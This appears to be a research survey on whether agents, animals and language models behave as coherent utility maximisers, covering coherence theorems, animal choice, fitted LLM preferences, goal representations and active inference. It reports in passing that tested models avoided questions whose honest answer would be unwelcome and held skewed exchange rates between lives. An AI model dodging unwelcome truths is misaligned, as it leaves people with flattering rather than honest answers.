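Even a perfectly coherent agent need not contain a utility function. We calculated the robot's 0.6 from its choices, and a lookup table could produce the same choices without storing that number. According to *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, economists treat utility maximisation as a mathematical tool and do not interpret it literally.

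The description also becomes empty if one can define outcomes as finely as one likes. Someone who rides a Ferris wheel pays money and ends up where they started, but nobody thinks the operator has exploited them, because they wanted the ride. Similarly, one could say that the agent in the money pump values the trades themselves, from A to C to B and back to A. In the extreme case, an outcome is the entire history of what the agent observed and did, and an observer can assign a utility of 1 to the history that occurred and 0 to every other. Even if a robot tosses a coin at every junction, the observer can give all histories the same utility, so that its random choices also maximise utility.

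The AI researcher Rohin Shah used this point in 2018 to argue that coherence alone does not imply that advanced AI will be goal-directed. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that such arguments still imply some pressure towards goal-directedness. This seems right for an agent that already cares about something in the world, such as delivering parcels, since it has a reason to stop wasting resources that would help it do so. But the arguments do not show that an agent will care about anything in the world to begin with. They yield testable predictions only if someone specifies in advance which outcomes matter to the agent.

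### Thornley's objection

The philosopher Elliott Thornley made a more basic objection in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). AI safety researchers had often cited theorems supposedly showing that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless one can represent it as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

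Thornley checked the cited theorems and found that none of them shows that agents must act as expected utility maximisers to avoid dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem are not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that an agent with inconsistent degrees of belief will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but this constrains the agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem connects undominated policies with expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

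Thornley's main target is the completeness axiom. An agent with no strict preference between two options may be indifferent, or it may have what he calls a preferential gap. If the agent is indifferent, any small improvement to one option will make it prefer that option. If it has a preferential gap, a small improvement may not be enough. For example, someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gains an eleventh dollar. But someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if the egg comes with an extra dollar. This person has a preferential gap, which completeness forbids.

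A trader might try to exploit the gap. Suppose the agent has the egg and the dollar. The trader offers the album in exchange for both, and the agent may accept, because it doesn't prefer what it has to the album. The trader then offers the egg without the dollar for the album. If the agent accepts that too, it has lost a dollar and gained nothing.

However, the agent's preferences don't force it to accept both offers. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, an agent that has turned down the egg with the dollar must refuse the egg alone, so it keeps the album.

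He also argues that following this rule never requires the agent to act against a strict preference. He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which offers are coming and that it can predict its own later choices. Such an agent gives up its current options only if it could later get something that isn't worse than any of them, so it will have an acceptable option when it comes to choose. The rule also can't exclude an option that is better than every acceptable one, because by transitivity the acceptable ones would then also be worse than something the agent had turned down.

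### Replies to the argument from incomplete preferences

Some replies to *There are no coherence theorems* concern its wording. One commenter said that the cited theorems are real and obviously bear on coherence. The same commenter found completeness a reasonable assumption and asked for a realistic example of a powerful and useful system without complete preferences. Another suggested a system trained to do nothing in unfamiliar situations, which would keep the default option whatever trade it was offered, even one with a small bonus.

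Shah considered the mistake benign. He and Thornley agree that, if an agent's preferences are complete and transitive, the complete class theorem connects avoiding dominated strategies with maximising expected utility. They therefore disagree about whether capable agents will have complete preferences.

The most persuasive argument that they will is Wentworth and David Lorell's from 2023, that an agent with gaps in its preferences misses trades that would together improve everything it cares about. Suppose the delivery robot cares about speed and clean floors but has no exchange rate between them, so it refuses any change that makes either worse. On half of all mornings it could save ten minutes by leaving one muddy footprint, and on the other half it could avoid ten footprints by taking one extra minute, but it refuses both trades. If it had committed to accepting both, then over one morning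 of each kind it would have saved nine minutes and avoided nine footprints.

An agent with preferential gaps can make this commitment too, because it strictly prefers accepting both trades to refusing both. But it will then trade minutes for footprints as though it had an exchange rate. Thornley's rule could have a similar effect over a long life, since each option the agent turns down restricts what it may choose later. So incomplete preferences can survive, but they may influence behaviour less and less. How much less depends on how often the agent meets such bargains and how far ahead it plans, and no theorem determines either.

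### Intransitive choices in living things

Many organisms violate the axioms, even though natural selection might be expected to produce coherent preferences if waste reduces the number of offspring. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, experimenters had roundworms choose between two odours at a time. At certain doses, the worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The experimenters ruled out the possibility that each worm ranked the odours consistently and the cycle came only from combining different worms' choices. They traced the effect to the way odours interact within single sensory neurons.

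Sharoni Shafir reported intransitive choices in honeybees in 1994, using artificial flowers that differed in depth and amount of nectar. In 2001 Thomas Waite offered grey jays raisins inside long tubes. The jays preferred one raisin at 28 centimetres to two at 42, and two at 42 to three at 56, but they did not prefer one at 28 to three at 56.

Other organisms have transitive preferences but change them when another option is added. Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman found in 2011 that a slime mould, which has no nervous system, had no clear preference between a rich food in bright light, which harms it, and a poorer food in the dark. When they added an even poorer food in the dark, the slime mould tended to choose the better of the two foods in the dark.

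Some apparent violations of rationality have a simpler explanation. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* reports that adding an inferior option changed starlings' choices between the other two, but the birds' experience with the extra option had also changed how hungry they were. When the experimenters removed this difference in hunger, the effect disappeared. This is a good test because the hunger explanation predicts when the inconsistency should disappear, instead of only accounting for it afterwards.

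### When inconsistent choices maximise fitness

John McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Alasdair Houston showed in 2014 that an animal can violate transitivity while maximising its rate of food intake, because the food in view is a clue to what will be available soon. Suppose a bird can eat a berry (4 units of energy in one minute), a beetle (7 units in three minutes) or a nut (10 units in five minutes). The bird can't search while it eats, so the net gain from each item is its energy minus what the bird would have found by searching instead. In a poor habitat, where a minute's search yields 1 unit, the net gains are 3 for the berry, 4 for the beetle and 5 for the nut. In a rich habitat, where it yields 2 units, they are 2, 1 and 0.

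If berries and nuts occur together only in rich habitats, and the other pairs only in poor ones, the best policy is to choose the berry over the nut, the nut over the beetle and the beetle over the berry. An experimenter who offered these pairs in a laboratory, where they don't indicate the quality of the habitat, would observe a cycle of preferences and could exploit it, although nobody does so in the wild.

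Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, found a similar mismatch in starlings. The birds preferred an option with a lower chance of food if it signalled immediately whether food was coming, although they had to wait either way and could not use the information. The preference disappeared when the signal came only shortly before the food.

Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that a predator can often use such information to abandon a chase. Suppose a chase lasts ten seconds. The predator catches 75 per cent of one kind of prey but learns the result only at the end. It catches 50 per cent of another kind and can tell at once which ones will escape. By giving up on those, it averages one catch every ten seconds, compared with one every 13 seconds for the first kind.

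Even random choice can maximise fitness. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* describes a population in which each individual makes one choice, and the number of its offspring depends on chance. Suppose birds nest in a valley or on a ridge. Three years out of four are dry, and each valley nest raises three young while the ridge nests fail. In wet years the reverse happens. An individual bird can expect to raise more young in the valley, but a type that always nests there dies out in the first wet year. A type whose members choose the valley at random three quarters of the time grows by an average of about 71 per cent per generation, the highest rate possible here.

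Some animals do satisfy the axioms. Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017) found in *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* that male fruit flies ranked females from different genetic lines transitively, and that these choices gave them more offspring. Overall, the animal evidence fits the view in *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys* that natural selection does not work by principles of coherence. It favours choices that leave more offspring in the animal's usual surroundings, and these are sometimes coherent.

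### Fitting utilities to language models

Researchers can ask a language model for thousands of choices, which makes coherence much easier to measure. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two possible outcomes they preferred, drawing the pairs from a list of 500 that ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. They then repeated the questions with the options in reverse order.

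They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the language model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

The fit improved with the size of the language model. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25 per cent expected if a model chose between each pair at random. Larger models also valued lotteries closer to the average utility of their outcomes, and their valuations of intermediate states more consistently reflected where those states were likely to lead. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility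 option more than 60 per cent of the time.

Some of the fitted values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. More capable models had utilities more similar to one another's, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute mainly to overlapping training data. If they are right, this similarity is not evidence that selecting for competence leads agents to the same goals.

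One weakness of the study is that the models only had to say what they preferred. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. Preference cycles were again rarer in more capable models. These models were also more inclined to choose the shorter version of tedious tasks, such as alphabetical sorting, than of creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. All 20 models avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. So the coherence extends to some real choices, though these are still choices between two options that an experimenter has picked.

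### One ranking or several

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) questions whether the remaining inconsistency is just noise around one ranking. If it were, a model that usually prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C at least as reliably as the more reliable of those two preferences. In nearly all combinations of seven models and four tasks, the paper reports larger violations than such noise could produce, and controlling for wording and option order did not remove them. When GPT-OSS 20B had to choose whom a runaway car should hit, it chose a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured the old woman over the athlete.

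This does not directly contradict Mazeika and colleagues, because the standard is stricter. Suppose a model chooses A over B 80 per cent of the time, B over C 80 per cent of the time, and A over C only 60 per cent of the time. These preferences contain no cycle, and the model passes the weaker test in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), which requires only that a model follow some ranking at least half of the time for every pair. But it fails the stricter test, because it chooses A over C less often than it chooses A over B or B over C.

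Chawla and colleagues suggest that each model mixes several consistent rankings. Suppose a third of a model's answers follow the order A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B. Each ranking is transitive, but overall the model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Mixtures often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. The number of rankings ranged from one for Gemma 4 31B on the car dilemmas to nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

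One of their results makes it doubtful that all these rankings are values. It also took nearly five rankings to account for OLMo 3 7B's answers about which of two American cities has the larger population. There is only one correct ranking of cities by population, so the inconsistency presumably comes from several imperfect ways of judging size. Similar rules of thumb could explain some of the moral choices. Chawla and colleagues claim only that the models behave as if they had several rankings.

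Models' preferences also depend on the task in which a question is asked. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no surrounding task. The models' broad rankings of outcome categories were mostly stable, but the exchange rates between outcomes changed by a median factor of 2.47. A model that valued two lives in one place as much as one life elsewhere might, in another context, need about five to equal that one life. In a related test that ranked countries, the preferences of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five models, changed the most. Greater capability may therefore make a model more consistent within a context without making it consistent across contexts.

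According to a comment quoted in the discussion of *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates*, Mazeika has said that the exchange rates move much closer to 1 when models reason before choosing. GPT-4o's ten-to-one rate may therefore describe its immediate reactions better than its considered choices.

Models are also inconsistent when they judge what someone else wants. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various items. If the person would pay £30 for one item and £20 for another, they should be indifferent between the first item and the second plus £10. The models' answers did not follow this pattern, and no single utility function could reproduce them.

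### Preferences that do not motivate

A goal should affect both which option an agent says it prefers and what the agent does to get it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this with seven models. The researchers measured each model's preferences over outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. Utilities fitted to these preferences predicted 94 per cent of new choices on average. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won.

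Judges who did not know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When Zhou and Ackerman simply urged the models to try hard, the judges preferred the result 77 per cent of the time, so the models could have done better work. The models did worse work when success was tied to an obviously harmful cause, so they did not ignore the cause altogether.

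Perhaps the models didn't believe in the sponsor, or had learned to do equally good work for any acceptable cause. Either way, the fitted utilities predicted what the models would say they preferred but not how well they would work for it. Agents that simply maximised these utilities would presumably have tried harder for the outcomes they ranked highly.

A different kind of test gives the model a goal and measures how fully it uses its abilities to reach it. Success rates alone cannot show this, because an agent may pursue a goal as well as it can and still fail through lack of ability, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) accounts for this by first measuring the abilities that a task requires. For example, if a model can measure blocks accurately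 and stack them reliably, one can calculate how tall a tower it should be able to build. Most of the models tested, which are now fairly old, fell short of what their measured abilities allowed.

### Errors that serve no goal

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) asks whether models fail because they consistently pursue the wrong thing or because they behave inconsistently. It divides error into bias, which is the same every time, and variance, which changes between attempts. If a delivery robot always takes parcels to the kitchen instead of the office, its error is all bias. If it goes to a different wrong room each morning, its error is mostly variance. The paper defines incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance.

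They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Among answers to the same question, those with more reasoning than usual were about as accurate as the others, but their errors were considerably more incoherent, so question difficulty alone does not explain the pattern.

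Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose with model size, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards a function's minimum. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned what to aim for faster than they learned to pursue it steadily.

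The measure has two limitations as a test of goals. First, because it is a proportion, it can rise even when behaviour becomes steadier. If a small model has a squared bias of 0.4 and a variance of 0.2, a third of its error is incoherent. If a larger model has a squared bias of 0.05 and a variance of 0.1, two thirds of its error is incoherent, although its variance is half as large. Second, variance can come from ignorance. A robot whose only goal is to reach the office, but which has to guess which of five doors leads there, will make very incoherent errors while its goal stays the same.

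Inconsistency is also partly correctable. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several attempts by o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts, but bias did not change. An agent often can't repeat an action, but it can check a plan several times before carrying it out. All the tested models date from 2025, and newer ones complete much longer tasks, so the trend with length may have changed.

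### Shard theory

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, would explain why preferences depend so much on context. It holds that a trained agent acquires many shards rather than one utility function. Shards are influences on the agent's decisions that become active in particular circumstances. Training strengthens whatever computation led to reward, so each shard reflects the situations in which that happened.

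Suppose we train the delivery robot with rewards for successful deliveries. It might acquire a tendency to approach the office door when the door is in view, another to avoid people when the corridor is crowded, and a third to head for the charger when its battery is low. Its choice depends on which of these are active and how strong they are. None of them has to be about reward, although reward shaped them all. If the robot can plan, its shards may influence which plans it considers, and conflicts between them may lead to compromises that look increasingly like a single set of preferences. (Richard Ngo's theory of agents built from subagents starts from a related idea.)

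One can still describe such a robot with a utility function that depends on context. To distinguish shard theory from that description, researchers have to look for separate influences inside the agent. Turner and several colleagues did this in 2023 with a network trained to steer a mouse through mazes to cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the maze.

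The researchers found 11 channels in the network that tracked the position of the cheese. By changing the activations there, they could draw the mouse to other parts of the maze, though not always. When they removed the influence of the cheese, the mouse tended to go to the corner. The two goals were therefore partly separable, as shard theory predicts. But a mouse in a maze has very few possible goals, and nobody has yet divided a language model's values into shards in this way.

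### Goals inside networks and brains

Mazeika and colleagues reported that simple probes could predict an outcome's utility from a language model's activations, and that accuracy improved with model size. This shows that the model encodes utilities, but not that it uses them to choose. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found a wide gap between encoding and use in experiments on action choice. A probe predicted fairly well how settled an agent was on its next action, but steering the activations towards a particular action produced that action in only 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction.

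Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, had more success with smaller and more immediate goals. They gave a 32-billion-parameter coding model a list of operations to program in order, such as checking a list for palindromes and then counting its items. They found 122 attention heads (the units that carry out attention) whose combined output represented the next operation. Three tokens before the model began to write the relevant code, the researchers could turn this output into a correct verbal description more than 90 per cent of the time. When they inserted this output into an unfinished program in another programming language, the model usually wrote code for the same operation in that language.

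To work out what remains of this goal, the model apparently rereads the instructions and compares them with the code so far. It does not carry the goal forward from token to token. When Sen Sharma and colleagues made an enlarged set of 250 heads read the instructions for a different task, the model carried out the next operation from that task 94 per cent of the time. When the researchers changed only the heads' information about progress, the model skipped to the operation the researchers had predicted 57 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for randomly chosen heads.

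A user typed in these goals, so the result does not reveal any goal that the model would pursue without instructions. It resembles the effect of changing the destination stored in the planning robot, except that the model's goal is in the prompt, which the model rereads before every step.

The fruit fly has a similarly limited internal goal. Its ring of neurons registers which way it is facing. In 2024, Peter Mussells Pires and colleagues described a second group of neurons whose activity follows the direction the fly is trying to walk. When the researchers activated these neurons, the fly turned towards the direction the researchers had chosen. A third group compares the two directions and produces a signal to steer left or right.

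Experiments in which monkeys choose between amounts of different juices provide evidence for something closer to a utility. Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, respond to how much a monkey values each offer. In 2020 Sébastien Ballesta and colleagues found that weak electrical stimulation of this region while a monkey considered an offer raised the offer's apparent value and biased the choice toward it, while stronger stimulation made choices more erratic. In this task, at least, the monkeys' choices depend on a common scale of value.

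Experimenters have thus located and altered goals in systems as different as a fly, a maze-solving network and a language model. These goals are all local: a direction to walk in, a place to reach, the next operation to program. The values in the monkey's brain cover a wider range of choices, but only among the options in front of the monkey. No experiment has found a single utility function that ranks everything an agent cares about and controls its behaviour across contexts. The results on deployment context and incentives suggest that the language models tested so far do not have one. The coherence theorems do not require such a function to control behaviour either, because an agent could satisfy every axiom while choosing by a different local goal in each situation, provided those goals are consistent with one another.

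## Frameworks that claim to unite the two approaches

Some researchers think they already have a framework that covers both ideal and real agents. Such a framework is evidence of convergence only if some observation would count against it, because a framework that fits every possible agent gives no reason to expect any particular architecture.

### Active inference

Karl Friston and other neuroscientists developed active inference as a theory of how brains perceive and act. An active inference agent has a prediction model, which gives the probabilities of future states and observations for each course of action. It also has a preference model, which gives high probabilities to the outcomes the agent wants. The agent has no separate reward or utility function.

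Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, rank courses of action by their expected free energy, which is lower for better ones. Leaving out the agent's history, the expected free energy of action a is

G(a) = KL[P(s | a) ‖ P(s)] + E[H(P(o | s))].

The first term, risk, measures how far the predicted distribution over states, P(s | a), departs from the preferred one, P(s). It is the average of ln(P(s | a)/P(s)) over the predicted states, and is zero if the two distributions match. The second term, ambiguity, is the average uncertainty about the observations o that would remain if one knew the state.

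Suppose the delivery robot can leave a parcel in an unattended tray, from which it reaches its owner 90 per cent of the time, or give it to a receptionist, who gets it there 80 per cent of the time. The robot's preference model gives a successful delivery a probability of 95 per cent and is neutral between the tray and the receptionist. The tray's risk is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.95) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05), or about 0.02, and the receptionist's is about 0.14. (Being neutral between the two adds the same amount to both, so we can ignore it.)

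The receptionist always reports what happened, so that option has no ambiguity. The tray's sensor gives the wrong reading one time in ten, which adds 0.33 for ambiguity. The totals are 0.35 for the tray and 0.14 for the receptionist, so the robot chooses the receptionist, although the tray delivers more parcels. With a reliable sensor, the robot would choose the tray. Da Costa and colleagues compare this preference for unambiguous observations to looking for lost keys under a streetlight, where one would at least recognise them.

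They also compare active inference with reward maximisation in a T-shaped maze. One top arm pays $1,000 per step, the other costs $1,000 per step, and a cue at the bottom reveals which is which. With two steps available, the active inference agent visits the cue and then collects $1,000. Their reward-maximising agent makes its first move at random, because every location has the same expected reward at that step.

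However, that agent ignores the value of information only because it considers one step at a time. An agent that maximises total reward over both steps expects $1,000 if it starts with the cue or either top arm, and $0 if it stays put first. The remaining difference is that the active inference agent avoids the risk of trying an arm first. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that counting the loss as $1,001 is enough to make a reward maximiser avoid that risk too. Behaviour in the maze therefore can't distinguish the two theories unless someone fixes the preferences in advance.

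### What the derivation proves

Da Costa and colleagues derive expected free energy from assumptions about physical systems. They treat the agent and its environment as a single random process with countably many possible paths, and divide it into external states, observations and actions. They assume that the agent is "precise", meaning that a sufficiently detailed history of the external states determines everything the agent observes and does. They argue that people are precise because classical mechanics governs objects of our size. From these assumptions, they prove that the expected free energy of an action a equals −ln P(a), where P(a) is the probability that the agent takes that action.

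The proof is correct but less informative than it looks. P(s), which they interpret as the agent's preferences, is just the probability of each external history before one knows what the agent will do. Suppose a robot takes the door on 75 per cent of mornings and the corridor on the rest, for whatever reason. A complete history of the building includes which way it went. Once we know that it takes the door, every history in which it does so becomes 4/3 times as likely as before. The risk is therefore ln(4/3) = −ln 0.75, or about 0.29. The ambiguity is zero, because a complete history also determines the observations.

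This would be true of a robot that planned carefully and of one that tossed two coins and took the corridor if both landed heads. In practice, modellers use much simpler descriptions of the environment, for which ambiguity need not be zero, and they choose the preferences themselves. The formula then makes predictions that could be wrong. But the proof assumes a precise agent, and that assumption generally fails for these descriptions, so the proof no longer supports the formula.

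Critics have long complained that active inference can redescribe any behaviour. Da Costa and colleagues count a similar flexibility as an advantage. Any reinforcement learning agent that meets their assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with some prediction and preference models, which lets researchers compare the assumptions behind different agents. In this report's terms, the active inference model is an as-if description of the agent, much like the beliefs an observer can attribute to a thermostat.

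Defenders reply that the critics are testing the wrong thing. Friston compares the free energy principle, the broader theory behind active inference, to Hamilton's principle of stationary action in physics. He accepts that nobody can falsify the free energy principle, and says that experiments test particular models built on it. In 2023 Takuya Isomura, Friston and colleagues tested one such model by stimulating cultured rat neurons with mixtures of two hidden signals. The neurons came to respond selectively to one signal or the other, and the model predicted from early recordings how the network would change later.

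This is a reasonable reply, and the experiment could have failed. But the experiment was about how neurons learn about their inputs, so it is not evidence that animals choose actions by minimising risk and ambiguity. *Active Inference* (2026) proposes fitting models of this kind to AI systems to measure their agency. The fitted beliefs and preferences would be informative if they predicted what a system did in tasks not used in the fitting.

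### Two common models with different parts

In 2017 John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom proposed a standard model of the mind, later renamed the common model of cognition. They based it on three computer architectures for human-like thought: Soar, ACT-R and Sigma. It has five parts: perception, motor control, working memory, a long-term memory for facts and events, and a procedural memory for skills. About every 50 milliseconds in people, procedural memory selects one action using the contents of working memory. The model has no separate planning module, because Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom expect planning to arise from many such cycles.

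In 2022 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed a common model of the intelligent decision maker. He looked for what psychology, AI, economics, control theory and neuroscience share, and arrived at a model with four parts. Perception summarises the agent's experience as a current state. A reactive policy selects an action for that state, and a value function estimates how much reward will follow. The fourth part is a transition model, which the agent uses to plan and so improve the other parts.

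Both models have perception, a summary of the current situation, and something that quickly selects an action from it. They differ on the world model and the evaluation of outcomes, which Sutton makes separate parts. In the 2017 model, knowledge of consequences can be in either of its two long-term memories. One could probably program Sutton's four parts in Soar, so the two models may be compatible. But if they are compatible only for that reason, their agreement places few limits on what an agent must contain.

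The 2017 model rules some things out, such as people regularly making two deliberate choices in the same cycle. In 2021, Andrea Stocco and colleagues, including the model's three proposers, tested its large-scale structure with brain scans of 200 people doing seven kinds of task. They matched each part of the model to a brain region and worked out which regions should influence which. The model fitted the scans better in every task than six alternatives, three of which arranged the regions in a hierarchy and three of which connected them through a central hub.

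This supports the proposed connections, but only relative to the alternatives that the researchers thought of. Brain scans of this type measure blood flow, which changes over seconds, so they also can't reveal a 50-millisecond cycle. In 2022 Holly Hake, Catherine Sibert and Stocco inferred the connections from the same data without starting from a list of candidate architectures. They found many of the connections in the common model, and important ones that it lacks.

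### A workspace in a language model

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, explains how the brain shares information. Many specialised processes run in parallel without awareness, while a small amount of information enters a workspace that they can all read. People can report this information and reason with it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models.

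The J-space is the set of activation patterns that can be built from a small number of directions, each corresponding to a token in the model's vocabulary. Each token's direction comes from calculating how a small change in a layer's activations would affect the model's tendency to produce that token, either immediately or later, and averaging the result over 1,000 texts.

One test gave the model the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The direction for "spider" was active inside the model, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced it with the direction for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swaps produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

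They also used another method to represent the hidden steps, and divided each representation into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside typically accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent of trials, but in only 6 per cent when they held the relevant J-space activity fixed, so most of the remainder's effect had passed through the J-space.

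A workspace should also make the same information available for many purposes. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps of number words failed especially often. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in a way the method doesn't detect.

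The most interesting result is that the model can do some tasks without the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. The model then said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Suppressing the most active J-space directions likewise barely affected simple classification, but it greatly reduced accuracy on questions that required several steps.

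These experiments could easily have contradicted the workspace account. The swap might have disrupted the Spanish prose as much as the answers about it, or activity outside the J-space might have mattered just as much for reasoning. The J-space is also a working part, but it shares information and is not a world model, a search or a goal. The information it shares can include the content of a plan. When the researchers replaced the planned rhyme "fight" with "light", the model changed the preceding word from "coming" to "morning".

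### How closely the workspace resembles the brain's

Gurnee and colleagues do not claim to have found the whole architecture that the theory attributes to the brain. They found no clearly separate specialised processors, and information passes through a transformer's layers once, whereas in the brain it circulates in loops.

Anthropic invited several responses, collected as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, suggest that a workspace may be a universal solution that biological and artificial systems converge on when they have to chain steps of reasoning, reuse intermediate results and report on their own processing.

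They were less sure about some of the details. About 25 J-space directions are active at a time, while most estimates of human working memory are three or four items, though later analyses suggested that the directions combine into only about six distinct ideas. In people, information enters the workspace abruptly or not at all. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the same happens in the model by blending the names of two countries at its input. The early layers represented the mixture roughly in proportion, but from a little over a third of the way through the network, the activations usually settled on one country. Dehaene and Naccache had asked for a test of this kind, and they count the result as a sign of limited capacity, though the limits may not be the same as in people.

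Researchers at Eleos AI Research, a non-profit that studies whether AI systems could be conscious, called the work highly significant but were unsure about parts of the argument for a workspace. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights. *J-Space*, an independent explanation of the method, reproduces a small example on an open model.

Part of the resemblance comes from the transformer's design. Every layer reads from and writes to the same running list of activations, which acts as a shared channel. Training, not the designers, led a small part of this channel to serve flexible reasoning while routine processing mostly bypasses that part.

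### Agents made of agents

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, outlined a more ambitious unification in 2025. He wants a "scale-free" theory, in which the same principles apply to the competing parts of a mind, whole people, companies and countries. *Hierarchical Agency* similarly calls for mathematics in which a group of agents is the same type of object as its members.

Ngo argues that expected utility theory combines agents badly. The economist John Harsanyi proved that, on reasonable-looking assumptions, a group that maximises expected utility must maximise a weighted average of its members' utilities. Suppose Alice and Bob each want as many as possible of ten cakes, and the group gives Alice's utility a weight of 0.6 and Bob's a weight of 0.4. Giving Alice every cake scores 6 and an even split scores 5, so Bob gets nothing. If the weights are equal, every division scores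 the same and the group has no reason to choose a fair one.

Members may also lie about what they want. Ngo therefore suggests that agents would agree on procedures that reward honesty, such as having one person cut a cake and the other choose a piece. He also starts from active inference, which he thinks lacks an account of conflict between an agent's own goals. He would add an internal market in which subagents bet on predictions, auctions in which they bid to control actions, and votes on values. He conjectures that utility maximisers who bargained over how to make decisions would often arrive at something like this modified version of active inference.

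If this were proved, it would be a striking example of the two approaches converging, but Ngo acknowledges that it is only a sketch so far. One critic objected that such a coalition is unstable, because its members could pick a leader at random, which would turn the coalition into an ordinary utility maximiser. Ngo answered that picking a leader at random usually serves the members poorly, and that countries that don't become dictatorships tend to overtake those that do.

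Another commenter doubted that a theory that is the same at every scale could predict much. Selection might explain why ants in a colony cooperate, since they survive or die together, but it doesn't explain how millions of unrelated people build a country. The theory does not yet rule out any observation. Chawla and colleagues fitted several rankings to language models' preferences, but this result is compatible both with bargaining subagents and with rules of thumb that never bargain. A better test would be to look for internal bids or votes in a network and see whether altering them changes the outcome.

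### Different models for different purposes

In *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, Hallgren (2026) does not expect the sciences to arrive at one theory. He follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in treating agency as a way of predicting behaviour. Describing something as an agent compresses a lot of detail into a few terms, such as its goals and memory, and the choice of terms depends on what one wants to predict.

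Hallgren's main example is a slime mould that finds the shortest path through a maze to food. A control theorist can describe it with equations in which each tube moves towards a target density and exchanges material with its neighbours. A developmental biologist sees many regions pursuing local goals and coordinating through chemical signals. A computer scientist sees a distributed search for a short path. A cognitive scientist may deny that the organism is an agent, since it has no working memory or representation of its goal. Hallgren argues that none of these descriptions is simply wrong, because each captures something useful for a different purpose.

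The same project's preliminary comparison of six fields found that all six required goals, but control theory and evolutionary biology treated memory as optional. On this view, the shared picture of a world model, search and goal could describe a loose family of models with no common architecture.

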